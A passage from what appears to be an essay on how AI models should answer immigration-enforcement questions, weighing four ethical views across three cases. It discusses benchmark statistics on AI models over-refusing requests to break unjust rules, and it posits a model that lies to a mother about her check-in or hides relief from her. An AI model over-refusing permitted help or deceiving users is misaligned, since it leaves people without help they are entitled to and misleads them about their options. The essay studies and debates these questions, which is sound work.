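Yong's argument also implies that the duty not to undermine the government's control of immigration would bind an AI company more tightly than it binds any single migrant. One person who ignores a removal order hardly affects that control, but a product that taught millions of people to hide might.

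The company would also be acting on a moral view that many of its users reject. Miller and Yong both think that some immigration restrictions are justified, so the dispute isn't only between experts and politicians. A supporter of resistance could reply that helping escaped slaves was right even when most people accepted slavery. That is true, but it doesn't show that a company can reliably tell when the majority is wrong.

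Scale also makes wrongful refusals worse. If a law shuts out genuine refugees, an assistant that refuses to help any of them wrongs many people. Hidalgo argues elsewhere that citizens must disobey laws that would make them contribute to violating migrants' rights. His argument applies most clearly to acts like reporting someone to ICE, and less clearly to declining to suggest a hiding place, which doesn't contribute to a deportation in the same way.

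*The Ethics of Resisting Deportation* distinguishes between public contestation, non-cooperation, active frustration and violent resistance. An assistant can do a lot of public contestation by drafting letters to Congress and explaining appeals. Not volunteering information about its users is a modest form of non-cooperation. Finding someone a hiding place would be active frustration, where the doubts about an assistant's knowledge and scale are strongest.

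### Weighing the expected harm

A developer might instead ignore the legal category and ask what is likely to happen if the assistant answers. In its simplest form, the assistant should help when

*b* > *p* × *h* + *q* × *d*

Here *b* is the expected benefit to the user compared with the best alternative answer, *p* is the chance that the answer leads to serious harm to someone else, and *h* is how bad that harm would be. The chance that the answer defeats a lawful removal order is *q*, and *d* is how bad that is in itself.

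This approach explains some judgments that are hard to explain on the other views. Telling a family how to name a guardian for their children has a large benefit and almost no risk to anyone. Helping a violent man disappear could endanger the person he attacked. Breaking a minor rule may do less harm than following it, and a lawful act can do a great deal of harm.

But the formula doesn't settle the political dispute, because people disagree about *d*. Someone who wants removal orders upheld gives it a high value, while Hidalgo would often set it at zero or below, since he thinks defeating an unjust order is good. So two developers who agree on all the facts could still train their models to give opposite answers.

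The estimates are also easy to manipulate. If the man leaves out his conviction, *p* appears to fall, so the assistant rewards him for hiding it. An assistant also shouldn't use certain facts about a user, such as sex or nationality, against them, even though those facts might improve the estimate.

Supporters can partly answer this objection by choosing a policy for everyone who sends a similar message, as Anthropic recommends, and publishing it in advance. The man would then get the same answer whether or not he mentioned the assault. The developer would still have to choose a value for *d*, but people could see the choice and criticize it.

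### The answers for the three people

The four views differ most on the mother's question. Those who want removal orders upheld would tell her to attend the appointment and contest her case in court. Under the lawful-help rule, the assistant should explain that the consequences of missing the appointment depend on whether she already has a removal order. Hidalgo would say she may skip it if the law that threatens her is unjust. Yong would ask whether separating her from her children violates a human right.

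A mother deciding whether to skip an immigration check-in could be arrested there if she goes, or later if she doesn't. An assistant has no good figures for comparing these risks, so it can't be sure which choice would harm her less. It should tell her about both, and even someone who thinks she has a right to skip the check-in should want her to know the risks of doing so. The assistant should also suggest that she speak to a lawyer before the appointment, ask in advance for another date, and arrange care for her children.

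The case for helping the man with the conviction is much weaker, and there is little support for telling him where to hide. Miller thinks a campaign of violence against fellow citizens might justify expelling even a citizen. A supporter of open borders can still believe a state may remove a dangerous person. Hiding may also be a felony, and it could put other people at risk.

It could still matter if the assault was twenty years ago and he has served his sentence and lived peacefully since. US law forbids sending anyone, whatever their convictions, to a country where they would more likely than not face torture. An assistant that only refused would leave him unaware of that protection. An assistant should decline to help him hide but tell him about this protection and his other legal options.

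The asylum seeker is the easiest case while her appeal is pending. Her order generally isn't final until the Board decides, so she has no final order to evade. She may live with her sister but must report the new address, so ICE can find her there. An assistant should tell her this plainly, because keeping the address secret could break the law and cause her to miss the Board's decision. It should also explain that ICE may be able to detain her during the appeal.

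Her case becomes much harder if she loses. If she goes on to a federal court, she will usually have to ask it separately to pause her removal. Miller makes an exception to the state's right of exclusion for people with valid asylum claims, but someone has to decide which claims are valid, and the government would say it already has. Yong's test depends on whether she really is a refugee, so if the Board got it wrong, she may have no duty to leave.

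*Justice in immigration*, another article by Miller, adds that refugees have a claim on eligible states generally, not on the particular one where they apply. On that view, sending a refugee to a safe third country might satisfy her claim, but returning her to her persecutors would not.

| View | Mother who asks about skipping a check-in | Man with a removal order and a violent conviction | Asylum seeker with a pending appeal |
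|---|---|---|---|
| Uphold valid removal orders | Urge her to attend, and explain how to contest her case. | Decline to help him hide. | Help, since no final order exists yet. |
| Help with what is lawful | Explain the consequences with and without a removal order. | Decline, and explain his legal options. | Help her move and report her address. |
| Resist unjust law | Hidalgo would let her skip it if the law is unjust, and Yong only if it violates human rights. Whether an assistant may help is doubtful. | Probably decline, unless removal would violate his human rights. | Help, perhaps even after she loses, if she really is a refugee. |
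| Weigh expected harm | Explain both risks and how to reduce them. | Decline, because other people could get hurt. | Help, because a wrongful return could cost her life. |

None of the four views gives an assistant a reason to lie about the law, hide a deadline, or keep someone from learning about an appeal. All of them support telling the woman at the door what a warrant signed by a judge looks like, because even the strictest view depends on the government following its own rules.

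The arguments differ somewhat on violence, since Hidalgo allows some defensive force. But force is only defensible if it is necessary and proportionate, and a chatbot can't judge that from a message. The main disagreement is about practical help for people who have lost every appeal but still have a strong moral claim to stay. Declining to help them hide while explaining every remaining legal option would be consistent with most of the arguments, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who is sure that a particular removal is gravely wrong.

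### When an answer shows that a model is misaligned

Calling a model misaligned is useful only if people say what it should have been aligned with, though they often use the word just because they dislike what the model did. The standard could be the developer's rules, the user's wishes, the law, or what is morally right, and these can conflict. If a model found the man a hiding place, it would do what he wanted but probably violate its developer's rules. If it refused, it would follow the rules, but Hidalgo might still think it had wronged the man if his removal was unjust.

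*Blind Refusal* calls it a failure of moral reasoning to refuse to help someone break a rule that doesn't deserve obedience. In tests of 18 configurations of models from early 2026, the models declined 75.4% of such requests, and 59.6% of those that didn't require dangerous knowledge to answer.

Applying those figures to immigration requires care. The benchmark counts a reply as declining if it offers only general information or legal alternatives, so the answer recommended here for the man with the conviction would count as a refusal. Removal orders are also highly contested, while the benchmark leaves out rules that a reasonable person could defend, and the researchers say that contested cases remain unmeasured.

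In 57.5% of replies about these rules, the models discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed, and they often still declined to help. The researchers take this as a sign that something overrides the models' moral reasoning. That may be right, although human reviewers found less of this discussion than the AI judge did. But a model that declined wouldn't be malfunctioning if it reasoned like a person who thinks a rule is unjust but still won't help someone break it, perhaps because they think Congress should change it.

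The benchmark is more useful as a warning against judging models by how often they help. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of requests to break indefensible rules, while no GPT-5.4 model helped with more than 10.8%. But Grok 4 also helped with 33.5% of requests to evade fair rules. A model that helped the asylum seeker and the violent man equally could score well on the first measure, though it might simply be failing to distinguish between them.

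Critics who call a model misaligned over its response to a request about ICE would be clearer if they said which standard it failed. If a developer's rules require the model to explain the consequences of missing a hearing and it refuses, it is misaligned with those rules. If the rules require the refusal, any fault lies with the developer, and critics should object to the rules. When a model declines to suggest a hiding place or gives one view of a disputed legal question, calling it misaligned mostly obscures a political disagreement with a technical term.

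Deception is different because the model would be using a concealed judgment to influence the mother's decisions, and she couldn't correct for it or look for help elsewhere. The model might decide that her removal would be unjust and falsely tell her that the check-in was optional, or decide that she ought to leave the country and deliberately leave out the form of relief most likely to help her. People who disagree about everything else in immigration policy should be able to agree that either deception is misaligned.
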